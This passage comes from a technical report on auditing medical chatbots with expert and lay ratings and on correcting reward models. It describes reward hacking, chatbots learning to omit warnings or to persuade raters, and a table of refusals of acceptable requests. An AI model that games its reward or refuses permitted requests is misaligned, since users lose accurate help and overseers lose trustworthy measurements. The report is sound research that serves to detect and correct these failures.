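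The formula also requires two numbers that nobody knows before the audit, Var(*H*) and MSE. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried estimating them from earlier comparisons of other models and, separately, from a first batch of 200 answers, all judged by the expensive rater. At $25 each, that batch would cost $5,000. Those 200 judgements also count towards the final estimate, but after paying for them, there may be little spending left to reduce.

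### Giving lay ratings less weight

The estimator above trusts the lay ratings fully and then corrects them. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that can trust them partly:

estimate = expert average on checked answers + *λ* × (lay average on all answers − lay average on checked answers)

The term in brackets shows whether the experts' sample is unusually good or bad, judging by the lay ratings. A weight *λ* of 1 gives roughly the earlier correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the lay ratings. When lay ratings are plentiful, the best weight is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the lay verdicts. With that weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on expert judgements alone. But the developer has to estimate the weight too, which adds some error when expert judgements are few.

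However many lay ratings the developer collects, they help no more than multiplying the number of expert-reviewed answers by 1/(1 − *ρ*²) would, where *ρ* is the correlation between lay ratings and expert verdicts.

For 20% disagreement, the gain depends heavily on which mistakes lay raters make. Suppose again that experts approve 80 answers in 100:

| Lay raters' 20 mistakes per 100 answers | *ρ*² | Fewest expert judgements needed, compared with experts alone | Money saved at $0.50 per lay rating |
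|---|---|---|---|
| They reject 20 good answers | 0.375 | 62% | 23% |
| They reject 10 good answers and approve 10 bad ones | 0.14 | 86% | 4% |
| They approve all 20 bad answers | 0 | 100% | nothing |

The users in the last row cannot tell a wrong medical answer from a right one. Their ratings agree with the experts' 80% of the time but carry no information, because they would be the same whatever the chatbot wrote. Tuning the weight therefore helps most when lay raters are too strict and least when they are too easily satisfied.

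### Why lay ratings seldom do better than double the sample

Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose the cheap rater agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the experts approve the chatbot's answers. Then no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert judgements by more than half, even with unlimited cheap ratings. The proof assumes that experts check a simple random sample. Dorner and colleagues wrote mainly about AI judges, but they point out that the result also applies to crowd workers.

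In the example with 80% approval, 20% disagreement just meets this condition. At 10% disagreement, the condition fails and larger savings are possible. More generally, if the cheap rater makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the chatbot, where *ε* is at most 1, the limit is 2/*ε*. Lay raters who err on 10% of answers about a chatbot that errs on 20% could multiply the expert sample by at most four.

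The limit becomes stricter as chatbots improve. If experts approve 95% of answers and lay raters still disagree with them on 10%, the lay raters make twice as many mistakes as the chatbot. Experts would have to sort through two disagreements for every bad answer, which is hardly easier than looking for the bad answers directly.

Dorner and colleagues tested language models as cheap judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The best possible gain was below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, which suggests that a star rating may be more useful than a thumbs up.

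The problem persists with newer models. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and corrected each judge's verdicts using its measured error rates. Even with unlimited AI judgements, this method needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit in only 6 of the 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements about GPT-5.5, but measuring its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

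Choi and colleagues also calculated how expensive a human label must be before an AI judge saves money. For the six successful pairings, the thresholds ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $25 per expert judgement, all six would save money, while the other fifty would not save money at any price. The correction Choi and colleagues used has no adjustable weight, so a tuned estimator might have made some of the fifty worthwhile.

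### Pooling the labels in one model

Some methods estimate the raters' reliability and the chatbot's quality together. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents Maven, a statistical model that pools expert and crowd labels for yes-or-no tasks. Maven can fill in missing expert labels, and Meta has used it to measure models in its products. Its estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and varied less than those from expert labels alone.

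An earlier abstract of the Maven paper reports that for one production model, Maven matched the precision of an expert-only estimate while cutting labelling costs by 42%. The published abstract does not include this figure. A 42% saving would be nearly twice the 23% in the example with 10% disagreement, but below the limit of 50%. Because the figure comes from a single model, other developers may save more or less.

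*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when expert labels are especially scarce. With only 50 labels, a judge's measured error rates can be far off by chance. The method therefore uses the expert labels to estimate a plausible range for each error rate, and keeps the final estimate consistent with those ranges. This can introduce a small bias but makes the estimate less erratic. The basic version reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that treated easy and hard cases separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

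The simple correction is valid because the experts' sample is random, and it needs no model of how lay raters go wrong. Methods that use such a model can be more precise, but they also depend on the model being roughly right.

### Aiming the audit at uncertain cases

Experts learn little from checking answers on which lay raters are almost always right. Angelopoulos and colleagues' Proposition 2 therefore makes the chance of an expert check proportional to the square root of the lay rating's expected squared error on that kind of answer. Above a certain level of uncertainty, an expert always checks. Dividing each difference between the expert and lay ratings by the answer's chance of being checked keeps the estimate unbiased.

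Suppose 80% of answers are easy and 20% are hard, and lay raters and experts disagree on 2% of the easy answers and 42% of the hard ones. The average disagreement rate is still 10%. At the illustrative prices, experts should check about 8% of the easy answers and 37% of the hard ones. For $10,000, this gives a standard error of 1.39 points, compared with 1.75 when every answer is equally likely to be checked. Both designs use about 350 expert judgements.

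In practice, a developer has to guess which answers are hard. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots' answers, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. To reach a standard error of 5 points, an audit aimed at uncertain cases needed only about 40% of the usual budget. But the rater treated as expensive was an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict its verdicts. Lay people's ratings are unlikely to match physicians' so closely. On this test and another that used human labels, aiming the audit was only slightly better than checking the best fixed share of answers at random.

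Choosing which items to audit by the wrong criterion can also be worse than choosing them at random. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three AI judges and 10,000 items in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. Having humans check the items the judges were unsure about worked about as well as random checking, while having them check the items the judges disagreed on worked markedly worse. Using earlier audits to learn where the human verdict was hard to predict, and targeting those items, saved about 10% of human labels compared with random checking.

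The same problem arises when a developer audits the answers that lay raters disagree about, because the audit would seldom select a dangerous answer that they all liked. Every answer must therefore have some chance of being checked. That chance should not be tiny, because an error found in an answer with a 1% chance of being checked counts as 100 errors and can distort the estimate.

Grouping answers in advance is simpler. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was, then simulated audits of 200 answers. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a random sample. The error rose to 4.56 when they took the same number from every group, because most answers were in the high-confidence group and equal sampling left too few checks there.

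### Stopping an audit early

A developer who wants to stop paying experts as soon as the result is clear cannot rely on ordinary confidence intervals. A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time if the developer calculates it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. A developer who recalculates after every 50 checks and stops when the result looks good is more likely to be misled, because each recalculation adds another chance of error.

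Gao and colleagues build confidence intervals for the approval rate that stay valid however often the team checks the results. Their method assigns each possible rate an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The method therefore discards every rate whose gambler has reached $20. With at least 95% probability, the remaining rates include the true one throughout the audit.

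One test of the method measured how often an AI judge agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena. The method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to five points on either side of the estimate. The best competing method that also allowed early stopping needed about 1,100. Savings were similar on two other tests, which measured the political leaning of news articles and the share of headlines that were misinformation.

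Being able to stop an audit at any time adds a lot to its cost. The judge agreed with humans about 62% of the time, and at that rate a plain random audit with its size fixed in advance would need only about 360 labels for an interval of the same width. At $25 each, those labels would cost $9,000 instead of $21,750. A stoppable audit makes more sense for continuous monitoring, or when a clearly bad result would end it after a few dozen checks.

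### Ruling out rare harm

A chatbot can have an excellent average approval rate and still occasionally give dangerous advice. Suppose experts check *n* random answers and find no dangerous ones. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *r*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result.

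| Random checks, none dangerous | Highest plausible rate | Cost at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $7,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $75,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $750,000 |

If experts check 300 answers and find none dangerous, they can conclude only that the rate of dangerous answers is probably below 1%. A chatbot that gives a million medical answers a day could still give nearly 10,000 dangerous ones. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would give 100 a day.

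The $750,000 estimate holds only if experts find no dangerous answers and make no mistakes. If they find one dangerous answer, they need about 47,000 checks in total to support the same bound, at a cost of nearly $1.2 million. If they overlook a fifth of dangerous answers, they need 37,500 clean checks instead of 30,000. If they wrongly object to 1 acceptable answer in 100, they would raise about 300 false alarms in 30,000 checks, when the sample should contain no more than a handful of real cases, and someone would have to review every alarm.

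Lay ratings cannot solve this problem, because the corrected estimate still depends on experts finding the dangerous answers that lay raters approved, and those answers remain as rare in the expert sample as before.

### Finding the misses

To find harmful answers, developers often flag suspicious ones, such as those with a thumbs down or a warning from an AI grader, and have experts check them. These checks measure how many flags are right, but not how many harmful answers went unflagged.

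Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found such a failure in a different field. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. When it flagged a posting as remote, it was nearly always right, so it would have passed the usual check of flagged cases. Yet it missed 55% of the remote jobs. In the tenth of the postings where remote work was rarest, it flagged 26 and left 3,536 unflagged. According to the employers' records, 16 of the flagged jobs and 44 of the unflagged ones were remote. A random check of 300 of those unflagged postings would have found about four of the 44.

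The jobs the model missed also paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because better-paid jobs tended to have long descriptions that mentioned remote work only once. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low, and labelling more postings would not have helped. A flag for harmful medical answers could fail similarly if it caught crude errors but missed fluent ones.

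Farahat's remedy is a stratified audit, which samples flagged and unflagged cases separately and looks hardest where misses are most likely. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Group | Answers | Dangerous | Expected finds in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 40 | 12 |
| Unflagged, about doses or drug interactions | 5,000 | 50 | 3 |
| Unflagged, everything else | 94,000 | 10 | 0.03 |

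If experts drew 300 answers from all 99,000 unflagged ones, they would most likely find no dangerous answers, even though 60 of the 100 dangerous answers are there. If they sampled the risky topics separately, they could expect to find three. Each would represent about 17 dangerous answers, so the developer would correctly estimate that the unflagged answers on risky topics include about 50 dangerous ones.

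Even if experts check 300 answers from the large remaining group and find none dangerous, a rate of 1% is still plausible there, which would be 940 dangerous answers. Stratifying helps experts find harm where a developer knows to look, but ruling out harm elsewhere would take many more checks. In Farahat's audit, most of the uncertainty likewise came from the largest unflagged group, where one sampled posting could represent 300.

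Experts should also judge without seeing the lay rating or the flag. In Farahat's data, a reader who could see the salary seemed to classify postings differently from one who could not, though the evidence was inconclusive. The physicians who gave AI answers lower marks when they knew the source may have been swayed in the same way.

### After the audit

An audit measures the gap between lay and expert judgement but does not reduce it. If the audit shows that users' approval rate is 8 percentage points too high, the developer can report a more accurate figure. But the chatbot will keep learning from the same reward model unless the developer also uses the expert labels to correct that model.

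The result also no longer applies once the chatbot changes. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so each model needs its own measurement. Gao and colleagues assume that the source of the answers stays the same. Training on satisfaction ratings changes that source, and the change is harmful because the training rewards answers that lay raters overvalue.

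For example, suppose lay approval rises from 88% to 93% after a round of training. Subtracting the old gap of 8.3 points suggests that expert approval has risen from about 80% to 85%. But if the chatbot has merely become more persuasive, expert approval could have fallen to 78%, a gap of 15 points that only a new audit would reveal.

Repeating the audit for every version is expensive. With 10% disagreement, an audit with a standard error of 2 points costs about $7,700, so weekly audits would cost about $400,000 a year. When a developer compares two versions using separate samples, the errors of both audits combine to give the difference a standard error of about 2.8 points, too large to reliably detect a fall of 2 points. To detect that fall with reasonable confidence, the developer would need to cut the standard error of the difference to about 1 point, which would cost roughly $62,000 per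 version. Testing both versions on the same questions would usually reduce this cost, because some questions are hard for any chatbot.

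## Can a few expert labels correct a reward model trained on user ratings?

A developer can also train on the expert labels it buys for an audit, so that the chatbot stops learning the lay raters' mistakes. A few hundred labels can reverse a bias that shows up in them, but they cannot correct a flaw that none of the reviewed answers had, and they become less useful as training changes the chatbot's answers. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually replaced either the lay raters or the experts with simulated users, crowd workers, answer keys or AI judges.

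### Four constructions

Let *U*(*x*) be the score that a reward model trained on user ratings gives to answer *x*, and let *E*(*x*) be the score from a second model trained on expert labels. Developers can combine the two kinds of judgement in four ways:

- **Weighted sum.** The policy trains on *R*(*x*) = *U*(*x*) + *λE*(*x*), where the weight *λ* sets how much user score one point of expert score is worth.
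- **Learned correction.** The policy trains on *R*(*x*) = *U*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), where *g* is a model fitted so that *R* agrees with the expert labels.
- **Routing.** Experts label chosen items and lay raters label the rest. The label for item *i* is *ξ*ᵢ*H*ᵢ + (1 − *ξ*ᵢ)*G*ᵢ, where *H*ᵢ is the expert verdict, *G*ᵢ is the lay verdict, and *ξ*ᵢ is 1 if the item goes to an expert and 0 otherwise. One reward model then learns from the mixture.
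- **Minimum expert score.** The policy maximizes *U*(*x*) subject to *E*(*x*) ≥ *c*.

The weighted sum and the minimum both need an expert score for every answer the policy writes during training. In the Meta AI heart experiment, Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. Paying experts $25 to score one answer per example would have cost about $32 million. A developer therefore has to train a model to predict the experts' scores, and that model makes mistakes.

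### A correction that works, and a flaw it misses

Suppose that a user reward depends on two features of an answer, each measured from 0 to 1:

*U* = 0.6 × warmth + 0.4 × accuracy

Experts review a sample of answers, and the developer fits this correction to their labels:

*g* = −0.4 × warmth + 0.4 × accuracy

The corrected reward is then 0.2 × warmth + 0.8 × accuracy.

| Answer | Warmth | Accuracy | User reward | Correction | Corrected reward |
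|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but inaccurate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| Cooler but accurate | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
| Accurate, but omits a dangerous drug interaction | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | +0.12 | 0.84 |

The correction reverses the order of the first two answers, as the developer intended, but the third answer now has the highest score. Everything it states is true, but experts who saw it might have taken off half a point for the missing warning, which would have lowered its score to 0.34. But if every answer in their sample mentioned the relevant interactions, the labels contain no information about how much an omission matters, and no method of fitting *g* can recover it. Further training will then favour leaving out warnings whenever that makes an answer sound warmer.

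As in an audit, a small sample of expert-labeled answers will often miss rare flaws. The sample also needs variety, such as some warm answers that are accurate and some cold ones that are inaccurate. If every warm answer is inaccurate, the developer can't tell whether the experts objected to the warmth or the errors, and the correction may penalize warmth in accurate answers.

### Fitting the correction

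Developers usually fit *g* to comparisons. For two answers *x* and *y*, the corrected reward implies that an expert will prefer *x* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−[*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)])

Training keeps *U* fixed and adjusts *g* to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add two penalties to this procedure. One keeps *g* close to zero on pairs where the original reward already agrees with the human choice. The other applies where they disagree and keeps *g* close to zero on the preferred option, so the repair mostly lowers the rejected option's score instead of raising the preferred option's. In the example, the repair would mostly lower the score of the warm, inaccurate answer.

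Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reason that reward hacking usually comes from a reward that scores something too highly. If so, a few targeted deductions may be enough, and learning them should take fewer labels than learning a whole reward from scratch. The first penalty is risky because a user reward can rank a pair correctly for the wrong reason, such as when the accurate answer is also the warmer one. The researchers weaken both penalties over successive rounds in case the assumptions behind them are false. On simulated control tasks known for reward hacking, their method matched or beat every alternative they tried and needed far fewer preferences. They simulated the human choices and did not test the method on language models.

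Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in robotics. In *Residual Reward Models*, they also added a learned correction to an existing reward, and compared this with retraining the existing reward model directly on the new preferences. On a simulated button-pressing task, the robot never exceeded 20% success with the retrained model, but reached 100% with the separate correction. Their correction could change the reward at each step by at most about one standard deviation of the original reward. A similar limit for a chatbot would reduce the damage from bad labels, but the correction would be too small to fix the reward for an answer that users overrate by more than the limit.

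### Changing how much each rating counts

Developers can also use expert labels to decide which user ratings to trust. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) gave every rating a starting weight of 1. They trained a reward model on the weighted ratings, calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors on a trusted set of labels, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process.

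They applied this to 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The trusted set held 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, which qualified annotators or automatic checkers had labelled. On a separate test set of the same kind, the unweighted reward model had a loss of 0.663. Giving each answer a 50% chance of being better would produce a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned almost nothing from user preferences about which technical answer was better. Reweighting lowered the loss to 0.557. This raised the typical probability the model gave to the better answer from about 52% to about 57%, an improvement that still left it a weak guide.

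At $25 each, 6,796 expert comparisons would cost about $170,000. Driss and colleagues also tried smaller budgets, and tested whether trusted labels were better used for setting the weights or for ordinary training. At every budget, reserving 250 labels for the weights and training on the rest worked best. The smallest budget was about 1,700 comparisons, or $42,500, so the experiment does not show that 250 labels are enough by themselves.

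Because the weights cannot be negative, reweighting can remove the influence of a rating that favors a warm, wrong answer, but it cannot turn that rating into a vote for the other answer. Reweighting therefore helps when some users' ratings reflect accuracy and others' do not. If all users share the bias, there are no better ratings to give more weight to.

A cheaper filter deals only with careless clicking. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people would choose the stronger model's answer with probability *p*, a user with attentiveness *η* chooses it with probability

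½ + *η*(*p* − ½)

If *p*, the chance that a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, is 70%, a half-attentive user picks it 60% of the time and someone clicking at random 50%. The developer keeps only the ratings of users who appear attentive. Cai and Li suggest that a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts would be enough to estimate *p*. At $25 each, thirty labels would cost $750. But the formula has no term for a bias that careful users share. A user who always chose the warmer answer would count as attentive if the stronger model was warmer, and as a random clicker if it was cooler.

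### Meta's weighted sum

Han and colleagues tested a weighted sum on live users. They combined the heart model with a helpfulness model, trained on annotators' choices between answers, and a safety model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on hearts varied:

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
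| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Tripling the weight on hearts roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss in helpfulness, from about 4% to 16%. The smaller gain, at a weight of 0.1, is uncertain. Each version answered about a million prompts, and about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so the baseline would have received roughly 1,000 hearts and the 0.1 version roughly 1,100. The 95% interval for that increase runs from under 1% to about 19%.

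The repetitive goodbyes appeared only at the higher weight, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. That would matter a lot in a medical chatbot. Users also rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request, so the heart model gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering these cases out of its training data made little difference, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

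The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth is much of what users want. The heart model was poor at recognizing factual answers, so the user side of this sum could contribute almost nothing on a question about drug doses.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about expert anchoring. First, the paper calls the people who labeled helpfulness and safety "expert annotators", but it describes them as trained on guidelines, not as doctors, lawyers or other professionals. The experiment therefore measured a trade-off between users and trained general annotators. Second, each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model did not score replies to prompts from the heart set, so a warm but wrong reply to one of them was not directly penalized. A developer who wants expert scores to restrain user scores should apply both to the same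 answers.

Finding the right weight also takes a lot of computing and testing. Han and colleagues chose theirs by comparing complete training runs, each of which used 256 high-end processors for one to two days, and then testing the results on live users.

### What adding an expert score achieves

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, measured the effect of adding an expert score to a user score. They trained a model to interview people who wanted a website but knew little about software, and to turn their answers into a specification. The user reward fell whenever someone replied that they did not care about a question. The expert reward measured how well the specification matched what the user really wanted:

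*R* = average over questions of (progress score + user reward) + 0.5 × score for the final document

Before this training, the documents met 52.7% of the requirements. They met 53.6% with the user reward alone and 55.9% with both rewards, so the expert reward accounted for most of a small gain. The difference was clearer on three sections of the document that were not used in training, where the average fell from 50.0% to 48.7% with the user reward alone but rose to 51.8% with both. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 instead to write the documents and plan the interviews, the user reward alone no longer lowered the average on those sections.

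A language model simulated the "users" in this training, and another language model supplied the "expert" scores. The judge model was also given a full statement of what the user wanted, which no doctor reading a real conversation has. The design is practical only with an automated judge, because human experts would have to score each document and the progress made at each question.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of research ideas, gives a rough indication of how many labels it would take to build such a judge from real experts. It had two PhD researchers rate 2,000 proposed ideas each and trained one reward model on each researcher's ratings. On requests held back from training, the models ranked pairs of ideas in the same order as their researcher 77% and 80% of the time, compared with only 46% to 67% for models trained on AI raters' scores. A model trained on one researcher's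 ratings predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time, so a large part of what it had learned was common to both.

At $25 a rating, 2,000 labels would cost $50,000, though the cost could be lower because forming an overall impression of a research idea may take less than ten minutes. The resulting expert score ranks about one in every four or five pairs incorrectly.

Before scoring an idea, Gu and colleagues had a separate model rewrite it in neutral language, so that persuasive wording alone could not raise the reward. A medical chatbot's developer could remove warmth from answers in the same way before calculating the expert score, and use the user reward alone to judge tone.

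### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

A weighted sum allows an answer to make up for poor accuracy with enough warmth. With the user reward from the worked example, an expert score equal to accuracy, and *λ* set to 0.2, the cooler, accurate answer scores 0.60 + 0.18 = 0.78, and the warm, inaccurate one scores 0.72. But if training produces an answer with perfect warmth and an accuracy of 0.6, that answer scores 0.84 + 0.12 = 0.96, higher than both. Raising *λ* increases the warmth needed to offset a given loss of accuracy, but warmth can still offset some inaccuracy.

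A minimum expert score of 0.8 rules out the charming answer, however much users like it. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a similar rule to fix the goodbyes, which is to optimize for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. They expect the helpfulness model to give "bye" a high score at the natural end of a conversation and a low score elsewhere.

A minimum expert score has its own weaknesses. Above the threshold, only users' weak preference for accuracy rewards further accuracy. The expert model's mistakes also do more harm, because training favors the answers users like most among those that pass, and these will include charming answers that should have failed. A minimum on the average score is also much looser than a minimum on each answer. If ninety answers score 0.9 and ten score 0.1, the average is 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.8 despite the ten bad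 answers. A minimum becomes a safety veto when it is applied to every reply before a user sees it.

The number of expert labels needed depends on how reliable the expert model must be near the threshold. Labels on obviously good or terrible answers do little to locate the threshold, so a developer should spend most of the labeling budget on borderline cases.

### Sending chosen items to experts

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method for deciding which comparisons people should label and which an AI can label. The team collected more than 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by both crowd workers and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two sets of labels and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from the kinds of comparisons people labeled. The formula let them search through many mixtures without training a model on each.

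A mixture with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. If the same share held for experts and lay raters, labelling 10,000 items would cost about $96,000 instead of $250,000, but it would still take about 3,700 expert labels, which is more than "a few". The first project would save nothing, since fitting the formula requires both kinds of label on every item. Later projects would save money if the formula carries over to new data, as it did to three other collections of preferences.

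Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity and moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts did not need a person and that the hardest ones were as difficult for people as for the AI. But these people were crowd workers. A cardiologist might help most on the questions they found hardest, so a developer should measure this pattern again with experts before copying it.

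There is also some doubt about RewardBench, a standard test that Miranda's team used to judge reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that, above about 80, higher RewardBench scores did not reliably come with better results on seven newer tests.

Liu and colleagues use the reward model's errors to decide which comparisons to label next. People first verify a set of comparisons, using search engines and AI tools where needed. For each one, the system retrieves similar unverified comparisons, and it retrieves more when the reward model gave the correct choice a lower probability, *p*. If *p* is 0.5 or less, it retrieves eight. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, which is two when *p* is 0.75. AI graders then label the retrieved comparisons, using similar human-verified examples as a reference. The team ran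 eight rounds of this.

The method appeals to developers because one expert label guides several cheap AI labels. At five cents per AI judgement, a $25 expert label and eight AI labels cost $25.40. But the search starts from errors in the verified set, so if no expert has labelled an answer that omits an interaction, the search will not target other answers with that error.

### Calibration: cheap, but it cannot reorder answers

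Calibration asks much less of expert labels than the four constructions do. A calibrated reward is one whose scores are true probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built such a reward for mathematics. An AI judge estimates the probability *p* that an answer is correct, and a two-number formula adjusts it:

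*r* = *σ*(*a* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *b*)

Here *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which turns any number back into a probability. They fitted *a* = 1.04 and *b* = −0.56, which lowered a raw score of 0.5 to 0.36 and a raw score of 0.8 to 0.71.

In tests on fixed data, the judge came close to its best performance with about 100 labels, which would cost $2,500 if experts provided them. The training runs used 1,024 labels, which would cost $25,600. A small language model trained on this reward improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard mathematics test. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the true share of correct answers and did not drift.

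The calibration failed on the hardest problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model mostly got wrong, the judge's estimated chance of a correct answer averaged 28%, but the true figure was 17%. They had fitted the two calibration numbers on answers to problems of mixed difficulty, 36% of which were correct. The judge was also overconfident about code, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct.

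The obvious remedy is to collect new labels from the difficult area. For code, refitting on 100 labels cut the average gap between stated and true probability from about 14 points to 9. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose doing the same for hard mathematics problems but have not tried it. The remedy may work less well in medicine because two doctors often disagree about the same answer, whereas the code and mathematics labels came from automatic tests and answer keys.

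Calibration also cannot repair a biased ranking. As long as *a* is positive, the formula changes scores but not their order, so a warm, inaccurate answer that starts ahead of an accurate one stays ahead. If user ratings carry no information about accuracy, a good fit will give every answer nearly the same probability. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but they leave the policy with nothing to learn. Calibration is more useful for supporting the other constructions, since a minimum expert score of 0.8 means little unless 0.8 means the same thing for easy and hard questions.

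### When expert labels need renewing

Expert labels go out of date as training moves the chatbot towards answers that no rater has seen. The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the chatbot again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

They ran four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The reward models became harder to exploit with each round, though for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. Retraining on the labels from all rounds together worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the newest labels, so old expert labels are worth keeping.

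Restarting each round of policy training from the original model was reliable, but policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to unlearn bad behavior they had picked up there. A corrected reward may therefore not be enough to fix a chatbot that has already learned to leave out warnings.

At $25 per comparison, four such rounds would cost $100,000. The experiment used small models, with a larger reward model in place of human raters, so a real medical chatbot could need quite a different number of rounds.

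Some rewards remain usable through a round of training without new labels. Gu and colleagues froze their reward models before training, and the two researchers then preferred the trained model's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, although chance could explain either result. Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibration held for 100 steps on problems of ordinary difficulty but failed when the kind of problem changed. A developer should therefore buy new labels when the chatbot takes on a new specialty or harder questions, as well as after each substantial round of training on the reward.

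A small batch of expert labels can show whether a full renewal is due. Experts would judge 100 random answers from the new version, and the developer would compare the share they approve with the average calibrated reward. An overestimate like the one on hard mathematics problems, 28% against 17%, is about three times the standard error, so a $2,500 batch would usually be enough to detect it, but a gap of five points could easily go unnoticed.

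If the batch reveals a problem, the experts' next comparisons should focus on what has changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect new preferences in each round by pairing the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. For a chatbot, experts could compare the old and new versions' answers to the same questions. Where the two answers are nearly the same, the developer can skip the comparison and save the $25.

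## Can experts write rubrics and leave the grading to an AI?

Experts can write a rubric before there are any answers to judge, whereas correcting a reward model requires their verdicts on finished answers. At the illustrative prices, a rubric with an AI grader is cheaper than direct expert review when a developer has at least four answers to the same question to grade. AI graders apply a rubric's criteria about as reliably as a single doctor, but an answer can contain a serious error without losing points if no criterion covers it.

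### Scoring one question

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. A physician writes six criteria and assigns points to each, with negative points for anything a good answer should avoid. The AI grader checks an answer against one criterion at a time, reading it alongside the question and marking the criterion as met or not met.

| Criterion | Points | Cautious answer | Thorough but permissive answer |
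|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | +10 | met | met |
| Advises against ibuprofen unless the prescriber agrees | +8 | met | not met |
| Suggests asking about acetaminophen instead | +5 | not met | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Says that a few days of ibuprofen is fine without asking anyone | −10 | not met | met |
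| **Total** | | **20** | **12** |

The HealthBench method, which Hisada and colleagues also follow, divides an answer's points by the most it could have earned:

score = (sum of *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive *w*ⱼ)

Here *w*ⱼ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The positive points add up to 30, so the cautious answer scores 20/30 = 0.67 and the permissive one 12/30 = 0.40. Without the penalty, the permissive answer would have scored 0.73, higher than the cautious one. A brief yes that met only the last two criteria would score −8/30, or −0.27.

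### HealthBench and its grader

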